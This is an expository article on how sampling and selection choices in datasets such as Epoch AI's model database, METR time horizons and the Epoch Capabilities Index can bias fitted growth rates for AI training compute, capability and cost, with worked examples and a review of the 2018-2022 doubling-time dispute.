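# Sampling and selection bias in datasets of AI compute, capability and cost trends

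## Trend datasets and the growth rates fitted to them

Researchers measure the pace of AI development by listing AI systems with their release dates and fitting a line through a number recorded for each system, such as the computation used in training, a score on tests of ability, or a cost or price. No complete register of AI systems exists, so researchers compile these lists by hand from papers, company announcements, test results and news reports. Selection bias is an error in an estimate caused by systematic differences between the entries in a dataset and those they should represent. In trend work the estimate is usually a growth rate, which selection bias can distort even when every number on the list is correct.

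Early estimates of the growth in training compute differ widely. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI fitted a trend to 15 systems and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is nearly twelvefold growth a year. Alex Lyzhov later added seven newer models and put the doubling time for 2018 to 2020 at more than two years, or less than 1.5-fold growth a year. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compiled 123 systems and found a doubling time of about six months for 2010 to 2022, or fourfold growth a year. The different periods explain some of the spread. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the rest to small samples and to fitting one line through two populations, ordinary models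 and a few very large ones.

### What the datasets record

Their list grew into the main public database of AI models, now maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The database holds 3,731 models, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. Nearly all have a release date, but only 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute and only 225 (6%) have a training cost. Epoch AI marks 1,128 of them as notable for their citations, state-of-the-art results, use, cost or historical importance, and most published compute trends use that subset. Price series come from separate lists of what companies charge to run a model. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

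Capability is harder to record because it has no natural unit. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, uses human working time. An AI system's time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the system is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI system works, which is typically much less time than a person needs. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

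The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. A single benchmark covers only a few years of progress before the best models score close to the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, addresses this by using models that took several tests to estimate how hard each test is relative to the others. This puts all the models on one scale, even if no test covers them all. According to Epoch AI, the index currently draws on 41 benchmarks. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

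### The line and its units

Compute, prices and time horizons tend to change by a roughly constant factor each year and not by a constant amount. Growth of that kind becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the standard method is to fit

log₁₀(y) = a + bt

where y is the quantity, t is the release date in years, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope. The slope is in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. The yearly multiple is 10 to the power b. The doubling time is log₁₀(2)/b years, or about 3.6/b months.

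| Slope (OOM a year) | Yearly multiple | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6x | 18 months |
| 0.4 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| 0.6 | 4x | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 5x | 5.2 months |
| 1.0 | 10x | 3.6 months |

Rounding a small slope can substantially change the doubling time it implies. For 1952 to 2010, Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.2 OOM a year and a doubling time of 21.3 months, but a slope of exactly 0.2 would give 18 months. When a price is falling, the slope is negative and the same formula gives the halving time.

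Least squares, the usual fitting method, chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(log₁₀ y − m) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average release date and m is the average of log₁₀ y. Each entry's influence on the slope is in proportion to its distance from the average date. Adding or losing a model in the middle of the period hardly matters, while one near either end can matter a lot.

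In a typical application, Epoch AI started with more than 2,700 models, kept the notable ones from 2010 onwards that had both a date and a compute figure, and fitted a line to the remaining 428. The fitted growth rate was 4.7x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. This narrow interval reflects only the scatter of those 428 models around the line and does not account for the models that were excluded.

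METR (2026) fits the same kind of line to time horizons and finds a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, or roughly 3.6x growth a year. Epoch AI instead fits its ECI trend to the score itself, so the slope is in points a year and the trend has no doubling time.

### What the line should describe

A fitted growth rate can be judged only against its target quantity, which is what the trend is meant to describe, such as the compute of the largest training run each year or of the typical published model. These can grow at different rates. Suppose the typical notable model's compute grows by 0.6 OOM (about 4x) a year. If the richest developers raise their budgets faster than everyone else, so that the gap between the largest run and the typical model widens by 0.1 OOM a year, the largest run grows by 0.7 OOM (about 5x) a year. An analyst who reports 4x for the typical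 model and another who reports 5x for the largest run are then both correct.

In an analysis of models released up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that compute had grown 4.1x a year since 2010 for notable models and 5.3x a year for frontier models, defined here as the ten largest training runs up to each date. The compute of notable language models had grown 9.5x a year since June 2017. Epoch AI attributes this faster growth to language models starting small and having to catch up with the rest of the field. Once they reached the frontier, around mid-2020, growth among the largest of them slowed to about 5x a year. The 9.5x rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the largest runs will keep growing, though it reasonably describes the catch-up period.

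"The best public model" is another distinct target. Ability depends on training methods as well as compute, so it can start to improve much faster while compute grows at a steady rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Within that period, growth in the top ECI scores sped up to 14 points a year after the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type.

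Datasets limited to public models also leave out models that companies use internally before release or never release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that in a METR study of Anthropic, adding recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's current pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier pace. Such models should be included in estimates of what the company can build, but not in estimates of what customers can buy.

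### How selection changes the slope

Once the target is fixed, the entries still need to represent it. For example, a hypothetical field might have only five models, one a year, with the trend across all five as the target.

| Model | Year | Training compute (log₁₀ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 22.0 |
| B | 2021 | 21.0 |
| C | 2022 | 22.8 |
| D | 2023 | 23.8 |
| E | 2024 | 23.6 |

The least-squares slope is 0.6 OOM a year, or 4x. If B, a small university model, had too few citations to get onto the list, and D's developer never disclosed its compute, the slope through A, C and E would be 0.4 OOM a year, or 2.5x. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by 1,000 and the second by 100. Omitting only B would give a slope of 0.45, and omitting only D would give 0.52. The two omissions have different causes, but both flatten the line because B is a low point early on and D is a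 high point late. Worse, the three remaining points lie exactly on their line, so the fit looks better than it did with all the data.

B is missing because it did not meet the compiler's rule, set in advance, for what kind of model belongs on the list. Such rules are unavoidable, and they bias a trend when they favour large models more strongly in some years than in others. D met the rule but is missing because the number needed for its entry was not available. In Epoch AI's database, compute is missing for well over half the entries and cost for almost all of them. There is no reason to expect these gaps to be random, since companies choose what to publish.

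Researchers can also select data points by the outcome itself, the quantity on the vertical axis. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes one such subset, the "large-scale" models, with a fixed floor of 10²³ FLOP. A fixed floor removes much of the field in early years but little of it later, when most serious models are well above the floor. This raises the early average much more than the late one, so the fitted slope is too low for the whole field. In the toy data, a floor of 10²²·⁵ FLOP removes A and B and leaves a slope of 0.4.

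Uneven sampling over time can bias a fitted growth rate even if the entries for each year are representative. In June 2026, the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that growth was about 0.2 OOM a year before 2010 and about 0.6 for ordinary models afterwards, so the slope of a single line fitted to both periods depends partly on how many models the compilers found in each. If growth had been constant, the imbalance would have made the estimate less precise but not biased it.

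For admission rules, missing information and filtering on the outcome, a short calculation gives the direction of the error. Let the target follow a straight line with slope b, and let d(t) be the average distance, in OOM, by which the entries for year t lie above it. The slope that the fit produces, on average, is

b + (the slope of d(t) against t)

If the excess d(t) is constant, it doesn't affect the estimated growth rate. When every year's listed models are ten times too large, the whole trend line moves up by one order of magnitude (OOM) and its slope is still correct. If the excess grows by 0.1 OOM a year, a true growth rate of 4x a year is estimated as 5x, and if it shrinks by the same amount, the estimate drops to about 3.2x. Over-representation of large, famous or well-documented models therefore biases the growth rate only if it changes over time.

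Measurement error is a separate problem, in which a model is in the dataset but its recorded value is wrong. Compute figures are often reconstructed from other information. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of ImageGPT, for which OpenAI reported using roughly 2,500 chip-days. Multiplying that by the chip's top speed and an assumed 30% utilisation gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI labels its best estimates "confident", with a 90% interval of about threefold either way, and its weakest "speculative", with a 90% interval of about 31-fold either way. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative. Capability scores also have wide margins of error. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

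In the toy data, overstating C's compute threefold doesn't change the slope, because C sits at the average date. The same mistake in E raises the slope from 0.6 to about 0.7. Independent errors like these largely cancel across hundreds of entries, so collecting more data helps. More data does not remove selection bias. If the rule for choosing entries drifts over time, a thousand entries will give a precise estimate of the wrong slope. Measurement errors can also drift. If compilers tended to guess too high for recent models whose developers disclose nothing, those errors would add to d(t) just as a biased choice of models would. Epoch AI states that its compute trend assumes no such tendency.

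## Which models enter a training compute dataset

A model counts towards most published compute trends only if Epoch AI's staff have found it, marked it as notable and recorded a figure for its training compute. Each condition leaves some models out, and the conditions changed as the list grew from 123 milestone systems in 2022 to 3,545 models by 13 June 2026.

### Epoch AI's admission rules

The entry requirements for Epoch AI's database are fairly easy to meet. A model must have reliable documentation that it exists and is relevant to machine learning, include a component that learns from data, and have been trained, not just designed in theory. A compute figure is optional. In the *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, the only mandatory fields were a name and a publication date.

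A model is marked as notable separately, and it needs to meet only one of several criteria. These criteria have become more specific, and in places stricter, since early 2024.

| Criterion | February 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Training cost | Not listed | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater |
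| Use | "Significant use" | Over one million monthly active users |
| Performance | Improves on the best result on a recognised benchmark | Best existing model at a task of genuine interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark |
| History | Historical relevance | Historical significance equivalent to the other criteria |
| Staff discretion | Not listed | At least as notable as the other models, in the staff's judgement |

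Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists documentation updates in June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, but none of the entries mentions the citation or cost thresholds. The exact date of the change matters less than whether staff re-marked old entries under the new rules. If they didn't, the standard changes partway through the series.

The citation rule favours older models because papers accumulate citations over many years. A paper that gains 500 citations a year takes two years to reach a threshold of 1,000 and ten years to reach one of 5,000. A small but influential model from a decade ago has therefore had time to qualify, while a comparable one from last year has not. Recent models have to qualify mainly through cost, use or record performance, all of which tend to favour large models. If the dataset is used to estimate compute growth for a target such as the typical influential model, the recent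 entries are too large and the fitted growth rate is too high. The growth of the field partly offsets this bias, since a new paper today has many more potential citers than a new paper had in 2012.

Delays in adding models have a similar effect over a shorter period. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The last few months of any snapshot therefore over-represent prominent models, and those months strongly influence the slope of the trend.

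When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI preferentially lists the version that used the most compute. This makes sense if the dataset is meant to track each developer's main effort, but it can bias the slope of the compute trend if the target is every published model. Suppose early papers each describe one model, while recent releases come in three sizes that used 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Keeping only the largest raises the recent average of log compute by one OOM and leaves the early average unchanged.

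Staff discretion is harder to assess, because an outside compiler could not reproduce the decisions. It does not always favour large models. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that is the most cost-efficient on an important task but not the best performing, and such a model may well be small for its date. Staff can also accept evidence other than a standard benchmark, as they did for GraphCast, a weather model that had been compared directly with other weather models. Epoch AI gives *Scaling scaling laws with board games* as an example of a paper that does not qualify as notable, because its models used little compute, it is not highly cited, and it did not aim for record results.

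### A cost threshold that moves with the frontier

The cost criterion ties the definition of "notable" to the cost of the most expensive model yet trained. The threshold is $1 million until that record reaches $100 million, and 1% of the record after that. The hypothetical records below show how this affects the range of qualifying models.

| Most expensive model so far | Cost needed to qualify | Middle of the qualifying range (log scale) |
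|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $10 million | $1 million | $3.2 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |

The middle of the range rises only tenfold as the record rises from $1 million to $100 million, then a hundredfold as the record rises to $10 billion. If models are spread evenly across the range, those that qualify by cost grow at half the frontier's rate (measured in OOM a year) in the early period and at its full rate later. The fitted line would therefore bend upwards when the record passed $100 million, even if the frontier had grown steadily.

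The compute needed to reach the $1 million floor rises as hardware improves, because the same money buys more operations. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation each year, the compute needed would rise about 29-fold in ten years.

Whether this selection counts as bias depends on what the analyst wants to measure. A threshold at 1% of the record applies the same relative standard each year, which suits an analyst tracking models fairly near the top but not one studying the typical published model. A $5 million model qualifies by cost when the record is $100 million but not when it is $1 billion, so cheaper models drop off the list as the record rises.

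Models that qualify by other criteria reduce this effect. Suppose a quarter of each year's notable models qualify only by cost, and their compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, against 0.6 for the rest. The combined slope is then 0.625, or 4.2x a year instead of 4x. The distortion is larger if the share that qualifies only by cost rises over time, because these models also tend to use more compute than the others.

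The threshold also depends on a single estimate, the cost of the most expensive model so far. If staff overestimate that cost threefold, the threshold will be three times too high, and models that cost between 1% and 3% of the true record will no longer qualify on cost.

### The biases acknowledged in 2022

Sevilla and colleagues described their notability criteria as fairly subjective. They said their list leaned towards systems that were published academically, were written up in English, and seemed notable to them. They did not expect the language bias to matter much, because most scientific research appears in English. They also noted that less information is available about closed commercial systems, and that some papers omit details needed to calculate compute, such as total training time.

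They expected the notability bias to favour large and recent models, and to make their doubling times too long. That may look like the wrong direction, since extra large models late in the period should make the line steeper. The explanation lies in their division of the data into ordinary models and a separate group of very large ones. From 2016 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.9 months among 60 ordinary models but only every 10.7 months among 19 very large ones. The very large models made up 24% of the total. If that share had been the same every year, the combined slope would be

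0.76 × 0.61 + 0.24 × 0.34 ≈ 0.55 OOM a year

which is a doubling time of 6.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues found 6.7 months when they fitted all 79 models together, so the very large models did slow the combined trend in that period.

But this result depends on the very large models' share of the list staying steady. These models used roughly 100 times as much compute as the ordinary ones. If their share had risen from 10% to 40% over six years, that alone would have added 0.6 OOM to the average, or 0.1 OOM a year, which is more than enough to cancel the slowing effect. An excess of large models makes growth look too slow if they are equally over-represented every year and their compute grows more slowly than that of the rest, but it can make growth look too fast if it is concentrated in recent years.

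Sevilla and colleagues also considered expanding their list to, say, 1,000 systems. Most additions would come from less-cited papers, which tend to describe experiments that use less compute. They argued that adding such papers evenly across each era would lower the trend line's intercept without changing its slope. But obscure papers from recent years are easier to find than those from decades ago. If most additions were recent, the later part of the line would fall more than the earlier part, which they expected to make the doubling time before 2010 slightly longer.

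The argument holds, but "uniformly" needs a precise meaning. Suppose that a year has n listed models, and compilers add k less-cited ones whose compute is on average g OOM lower. The average for that year then falls by

g × k/(n + k)

The slope is guaranteed to stay the same only if this drop is equal in every year. Adding the same number of papers each year does not ensure this if the original list has more models in some years than others. The gap g also has to stay constant.

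For example, suppose a list has five models from 2012, averaging 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 20 from 2022, averaging 10²⁴ FLOP. The added models use a tenth as much compute as the listed ones, except in the last row, where the added 2022 models use a hundredth as much.

| Less-cited models added | 2012 average (log₁₀ FLOP) | 2022 average (log₁₀ FLOP) | Slope (OOM a year) | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
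| None | 18.0 | 24.0 | 0.60 | 4.0x |
| 5 in 2012, 20 in 2022 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 0.60 | 4.0x |
| 5 in each year | 17.5 | 23.8 | 0.63 | 4.3x |
| 20 in 2022 only | 18.0 | 23.5 | 0.55 | 3.5x |
| 5 in 2012, 20 in 2022, with a wider gap in 2022 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 0.55 | 3.5x |

Doubling the list in both years does not change the slope. Adding five models to each year raises it, because five additions change a list of five more than a list of 20. A widening gap lowers the slope, and so do recent additions, as Sevilla and colleagues predicted.

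It isn't safe to assume that the gap in training compute between groups of models stays constant. Epoch AI found in 2024 that training compute grew 5.3x a year for frontier models and 4.1x a year for notable ones. At those rates, the gap between the two groups would widen by about 1.1 orders of magnitude in ten years. The gap between notable and less-cited models could change just as much.

The database also grew unevenly across subjects. It has 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018, and 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from the years since. Language models went from 46% of the two groups combined to 77%. If language models used ten times as much compute as vision models throughout, this shift would raise the combined average by 0.31 OOM even if compute did not grow within either group. Part of the shift reflects a real change in what researchers build, which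 belongs in a trend for the whole field. But Epoch AI also describes its coverage of language and vision models as less thorough before 2018, and its coverage of specialised subjects such as audio generation as probably worse.

### Chinese models without the notability filter

When Epoch AI compared compute growth in China with growth elsewhere in January 2025, it did not use the notability filter. Chinese models had historically been less likely to count as notable, so a list of notable models would have represented them poorly. A model could be among the largest in China and still miss every criterion if it was behind the world's best, had few citations and cost too little.

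The direction of the bias would have depended on which models were missing. If the filter had removed some of China's largest early training runs, the early points would have been too low, making Chinese growth look too fast. If it had removed mostly small early models, a trend for Chinese models in general would have started too high and looked too slow. Using the full database avoided this problem.

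Epoch AI started with 2,361 models and counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China. It removed separately fine-tuned versions of existing models, such as Med-PaLM, to avoid counting the same training compute twice. Within the Chinese and non-Chinese groups, it kept models whose training runs were among the group's ten largest when they were released, then selected the language and multimodal models released since 2018. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

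Compute grew 2.9x a year for the Chinese models after late 2021, compared with 4.8x for the others. Keeping only the largest run at each date, instead of the ten largest, gave 3.1x and 4.2x. The choice of trend line mattered about as much. A different rule for choosing between lines would have given 3.5x for China and 4.3x elsewhere, and would have cut the time Chinese models needed to reach the others' current level from about two years to about one and a half. China's growth was slower in every version, but the gap varied considerably.

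Removing the notability filter does not add models that staff never found. Epoch AI made a focused effort to cover Chinese models, but acknowledged that its staff had more difficulty finding models through Chinese-language websites and documents. It believed that few frontier models were missing for this reason. The language bias that Sevilla and colleagues expected in 2022 to be minor was therefore still a practical concern three years later, at least for models below the frontier.

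### Models without a compute figure

Every fit of the compute trend leaves out models that have no compute figure, as the earlier toy example did with model D. In real datasets, the missing models probably also include recent ones trained with large amounts of compute, because the companies that train many of the largest models publish little about their compute.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues suggested four possible reasons why compute had grown more slowly among the very large models than among the rest: a chip shortage, the difficulty of building large computing systems, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed. The first three would actually slow growth, while undisclosed models would only make it appear slower.

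When a model's training compute is unknown, researchers can estimate it instead of leaving the model out. For its comparison with China, Epoch AI lacked figures for some important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimated compute for 11 of them from their benchmark scores. It kept these estimates out of its main database because they were more speculative than most. Including them in the comparison did not noticeably change the results.

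Among models whose scores and training compute are both known, higher scores tend to go with more compute, so a model's score can suggest its compute when the developer hasn't disclosed it. But developers also raise scores by improving their methods. If a company needs only a third of the usual compute to reach a given score, an estimate based on other companies' models will be three times the true value. If the company's advantage grows each year, the error grows too, and the fitted trend in compute over time will be too steep.

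Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two, so they added random noise to the data when calculating confidence intervals. This noise does not account for estimates that are consistently too high.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, gave evidence of this tendency in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay on the company's website dated 4 December 2026. He was responding to a proposal that AI companies limit their pace of development using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less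 than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that outside estimates had typically been too high.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure that day. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports that McCandlish said AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and that publishing Anthropic's had a downside. He also said that Anthropic could not see other companies' training data but believed its own training was more efficient. If he is right, the overestimates may be larger for Claude than for other companies' models, so analysts should not scale down all estimates for closed models by the same factor.

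According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by McCandlish, the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining. That matches the definition in Epoch AI's 2024 guide, which counts pretraining and fine-tuning together. But the disclosure gives only an upper limit, and only for "most" models. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The disclosure shows that estimates tended to be too high, but it doesn't give the correct figure for any particular model.

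Nesov revised one of his own estimates because he now thinks two of its assumptions were wrong. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series initially used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming a training run on the scale of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a low-precision number format called FP8. He now thinks Anthropic used about half as much chip capacity and the more precise BF16 format, in which chips of that generation perform about half as many operations per second. Each change halves the estimate, so the new figure is about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below Anthropic's limit.

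Number format can also affect trends, even when the figures are accurate. In 2024 Epoch AI's database did not track the precision of the operations it counted. If developers move to lower-precision formats over time, recorded FLOP will grow faster than the amount of hardware they use.

The figures in Kaplan's essay also cast doubt on compute estimates based on test scores. Faisal reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. An estimate based on scores alone would therefore assign more compute to o3 than to GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5's lower loss suggests that it used more pretraining compute. The comparison doesn't show which model used more compute in total, because better data or methods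 can also reduce loss, and the later stages of o3's training also used compute. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic's index scores came from tests with different settings.

### Missing and overestimated models in a top-ten list

A missing model affects the top-ten list behind a frontier trend differently from an overestimated one. For example, if 13 models range from 10²⁶·³ down to 10²⁵·¹ FLOP, spaced 0.1 orders of magnitude apart, the average log₁₀ compute of the ten largest is 25.85.

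| What the compiler records | Average of the ten largest (log₁₀ FLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 models correctly | 25.85 | None |
| No figure for the three largest | 25.55 | −0.30 |
| Three times the true figure for the three largest | 25.99 | +0.14 |
| Three times the true figure for the three smallest | 25.91 | +0.06 |

When the three largest models have no compute figure, three smaller models take their places. The list still has ten entries, so the gap isn't visible from its length, but its average compute is half what it would be with the largest models included. If this loss built up steadily over five years, it would lower the measured slope by 0.06 orders of magnitude a year, and true growth of 5x a year would look like about 4.4x.

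Overestimating the three largest models doesn't change which models are in the top ten, but it makes the recent part of the line too high. If the error built up over the same five years, growth of 5x would look like about 5.3x. Overestimating the three smallest models moves two of them into the top ten, where they displace models that used more compute. Claude models may have had this effect in lists that relied on outside estimates, but Anthropic's disclosure is too general to identify which ones.

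Even errors that are equally likely to be high or low can raise the average of a top-ten list. An overestimate can add a model that belongs just below the cut-off, and an underestimate can remove one that belongs just above it, so the list ends up with more overestimates than underestimates. If companies disclose less over time and estimates become less certain, this effect grows and makes the trend line steeper.

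An error about one model also affects which later models are included. Overestimating a model's training compute raises the threshold for later models and can exclude some that belong on the list. Omitting a model that belongs there lowers the threshold and can admit others that were never among the ten largest. When a developer later discloses a figure, the compiler therefore has to correct that entry and work out the top ten again for every date from the model's release onwards.

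## Uneven sampling over time, fit windows and outliers

Even if a list contains the right models with accurate figures, the growth rate fitted to it depends on when those models appeared. Rewriting the least-squares formula as a weighted sum shows how much each entry counts:

b = Σ wᵢ log₁₀ yᵢ, where wᵢ = (tᵢ − t̄)/S and S = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is the release date of entry i and t̄ is the average release date. The weight wᵢ is how much the slope changes when that entry's value rises tenfold. It is positive for entries released after the average date and negative for those released before it.

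In a list with ten models in each of eight years, all dated mid-year, overstating the value for one final-year model tenfold raises the fitted slope by 0.008 OOM a year. The same error for a first-year model lowers the slope by 0.008, and for a model from the fourth or fifth year it changes the slope by only 0.001.

### When growth changes within the window

Single entries matter most at the ends of the fit window (the period the data cover), but growth matters most in the middle. Faster growth in the third year raises every later entry, while faster growth in the final year raises only the last few. The fitted slope is in fact a weighted average of the growth rates at each date u, with weights

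K(u) = (1/S) × the sum of (tᵢ − t̄) over all entries later than u

When a line is fitted to entries spread evenly over eight years, growth in each of the two middle years has a weight of 18% in the slope, while growth in the first and last years has a weight of 4% each. A change in growth that began in the last year therefore has little effect on the slope.

Suppose compute grows 5x a year for four years and then 3x a year for four more, so the true slope falls from 0.699 to 0.477 orders of magnitude a year. If a single line is fitted to all eight years, its slope depends on how many models the compilers found from each year.

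| Models per year | Share in the last three years | Fitted slope (OOM a year) | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in the first three years, 4 in the last five | 15% | 0.607 | 4.05x |
| 10 in every year | 38% | 0.588 | 3.87x |
| 4 in the first five years, 20 in the last three | 75% | 0.569 | 3.70x |
| 2 in the first five years, 30 in the last three | 90% | 0.552 | 3.56x |

Even sampling gives both halves equal weight, so the fitted slope is the average of the two true slopes. In the third row, the average date moves from the middle of the period to a year and a half later, and the weight on the first half falls to 41%:

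0.41 × 0.699 + 0.59 × 0.477 ≈ 0.569

The effect is smaller than one might expect from the lopsided counts, because the few early models are now further from the average date and each has more influence on the fitted line. But it compounds over the eight years. Compute grows about 50,000-fold in that time, while a line rising 3.70x a year gives only about 35,000-fold.

The choice of window matters far more in this example. A fit to the first four years gives 5x and a fit to the last four gives 3x. No row in the table gives the current rate of 3x, so even uniform sampling would not help an analyst who wants to estimate current growth.

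If growth is constant and each year's entries are representative, uneven sampling does not bias the slope. The expected value of each entry is then a + btᵢ. Since the weights wᵢ add up to zero and the products wᵢtᵢ add up to one, the expected slope is a × 0 + b × 1 = b for any set of dates. The dates affect only the precision, because the standard error is proportional to 1/√S. The standard error for the last row of the table would be about 37% larger than for the even sample, even though the last row has 100 models and the even sample has 80.

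### Thin coverage of early years and recent months

Epoch AI's database includes 215 models from before 2010, which were collected differently from the 3,306 later ones. According to Epoch AI, the older entries are mostly notable models mentioned in textbooks and reviews, and staff did not search systematically for others.

Growth also changed, from roughly 0.2 OOM a year before 2010 to 0.6 afterwards. If the models were spread evenly within each period, starting in 1950, a single line fitted to all of them would have a slope of about 0.33. That is closer to the older rate, even though 94% of the models are from the newer period, because the old models are so far from the average date. With equal numbers of models from each period, the slope would be about 0.27. Neither slope describes growth in either period, which is why most analysts start a new line around 2010. The exact starting year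 matters little, since Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.6 months starting in 2010 and 5.7 months starting in 2012.

Data on the most recent models are still incomplete. Epoch AI staff can take up to several months to list lesser-known models, and *Database updates* notes that they often add compute estimates after the entry itself and keep adding older models newly identified as notable.

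One version of Epoch AI's table of notable models with compute figures, which ends in September 2025, contains 64 models from 2023 and 22 from 2025. In 2023, 36 models (56%) used less than 10²³ FLOP, compared with two in 2025. Some of that change is real growth, but even if the cut-off rises by 4.7x a year, the growth rate fitted to this table, only about 30% of the 2025 models fall below it. Small models are therefore scarcer in 2025 than the trend would predict. Reporting delays and the notability criteria, which favour large models among recent releases, probably both contribute.

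A shorter window makes this problem worse. Suppose ten models are released each year, compute grows 4.0x a year, and the dataset is missing the less prominent half of the final year's models. If the missing models used a tenth as much compute as the listed ones, the final year's average log10 compute is 0.5 too high. A fit to eight years of data would give 4.2x a year, but a fit to only the last three would give 6.5x. An analyst looking for a recent acceleration would choose the shorter window and might find an acceleration that does not exist. Ending the window several months before the data were downloaded reduces the error but leaves out the newest models.

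Short windows also give imprecise estimates. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that compute had grown 4.4x a year since February 2022, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. That interval includes almost every rate of compute growth researchers had claimed in the previous six years.

### The dispute over growth from 2018 to 2022

Those claims began with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the source of the 3.4-month doubling time. Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. The 15 systems ranged from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing systems that DeepMind presented in late 2017. Results that used modest amounts of compute went in an appendix and did not affect the trend.

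The ends of the series largely determined the fitted doubling time. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, or about 18 doublings in 61 months. Those two systems alone give a doubling time of 3.4 months, the same as the fitted line gives.

Lyzhov (2021) argued in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the trend in training compute OpenAI published in 2018 had ended at about that time. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled around ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times larger than that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

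This conclusion depended on the estimates for a few very large runs. A commenter on Lyzhov's post cited an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. That estimate would have put AlphaStar roughly on OpenAI's trend, but Lyzhov's own was 2 × 10²³. The earlier estimate assumed that 600 agents each trained for the full 14 days, whereas Lyzhov argued that DeepMind added agents in sequence and stopped training the old ones. Another commenter lowered the figure to 6 × 10²², arguing that Lyzhov had confused chips with boards. Epoch AI's table now gives 1.1 × 10²³, which supports Lyzhov's reading.

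In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues tried to reconcile the two findings. They found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, but 3.7 months when they restricted their data to OpenAI's window. That window contained 31 of their systems, about twice as many as OpenAI had used, so OpenAI's small sample does not explain its fast rate. They then split the data at the release of AlphaZero in December 2017 and separated ordinary models from very large ones.

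| Period | All models | Ordinary models | Very large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months (from September 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 8.7 months |
| Whole period | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months (from September 2015) |

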